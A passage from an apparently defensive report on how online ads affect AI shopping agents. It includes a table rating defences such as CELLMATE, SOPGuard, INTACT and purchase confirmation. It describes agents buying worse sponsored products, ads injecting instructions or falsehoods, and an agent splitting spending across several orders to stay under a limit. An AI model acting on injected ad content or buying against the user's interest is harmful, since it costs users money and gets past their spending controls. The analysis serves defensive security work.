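Now suppose the ad is a sponsored listing for a $118 pair of boots, and the same shop sells a better pair for $80 further down the page. The listing is honest, so the ad platform or the shop accepts it. It contains no injection for the model to resist, and the agent types nothing from another site. CELLMATE allows the order because it costs less than $120. If the agent asks for approval, the user sees boots within the budget and has no reason to refuse. In the CAVEAT experiment, agents usually bought an inferior product once it had a sponsored slot, and a permission system would have allowed all of those purchases.

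A spending limit can at least cap the loss if it restricts the number of orders as well as the dollar amount. Meng and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to spend up to $50 could check out two baskets at $49 each, so their system can also limit the number of orders. Preventing the bad purchase would require the agent to compare more products or the user to see the alternatives alongside the request for approval.

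The table compares how the defences handle the four ways an ad can cause problems. The entries are judgements based on how each defence works and on the tests above.

| Defence | Agent obeys an instruction | Agent believes a falsehood | Agent buys without permission | Advertiser pays for a worthless click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad review | Sometimes stops it | Sometimes stops it | No help | No help |
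| Ad removal | Stops it if the list knows the ad | Same | Same | Same |
| Model training | Usually stops it in the newest models | Little tested | Helps | Little tested |
| Detectors | Often stop it, with many false alarms | Little help | No help | No help |
| SOPGuard | Asks before data moves between sites | Same | No help | No help |
| CELLMATE | Blocks actions outside the task | Same | Blocks orders the user hasn't allowed | May block the visit but not the charge |
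| INTACT | Asks before using third-party elements | Same | Little help | Asks before the click |
| Purchase confirmation | Stops payments if the user notices | Same | Stops it if the user reads the prompt | No help |

Most of the research concerns the first column, and hardly any concerns the last. Signed requests could help ad platforms decide which agents' clicks to charge for, but they don't prevent the clicks. A permission system could even leave an honest advertiser worse off. Many ad links go through the ad server, which records the click before sending the visitor to the advertiser's site. If the agent's permissions allowed the ad server but not that site, the advertiser could pay for a visit that the user's software had blocked.
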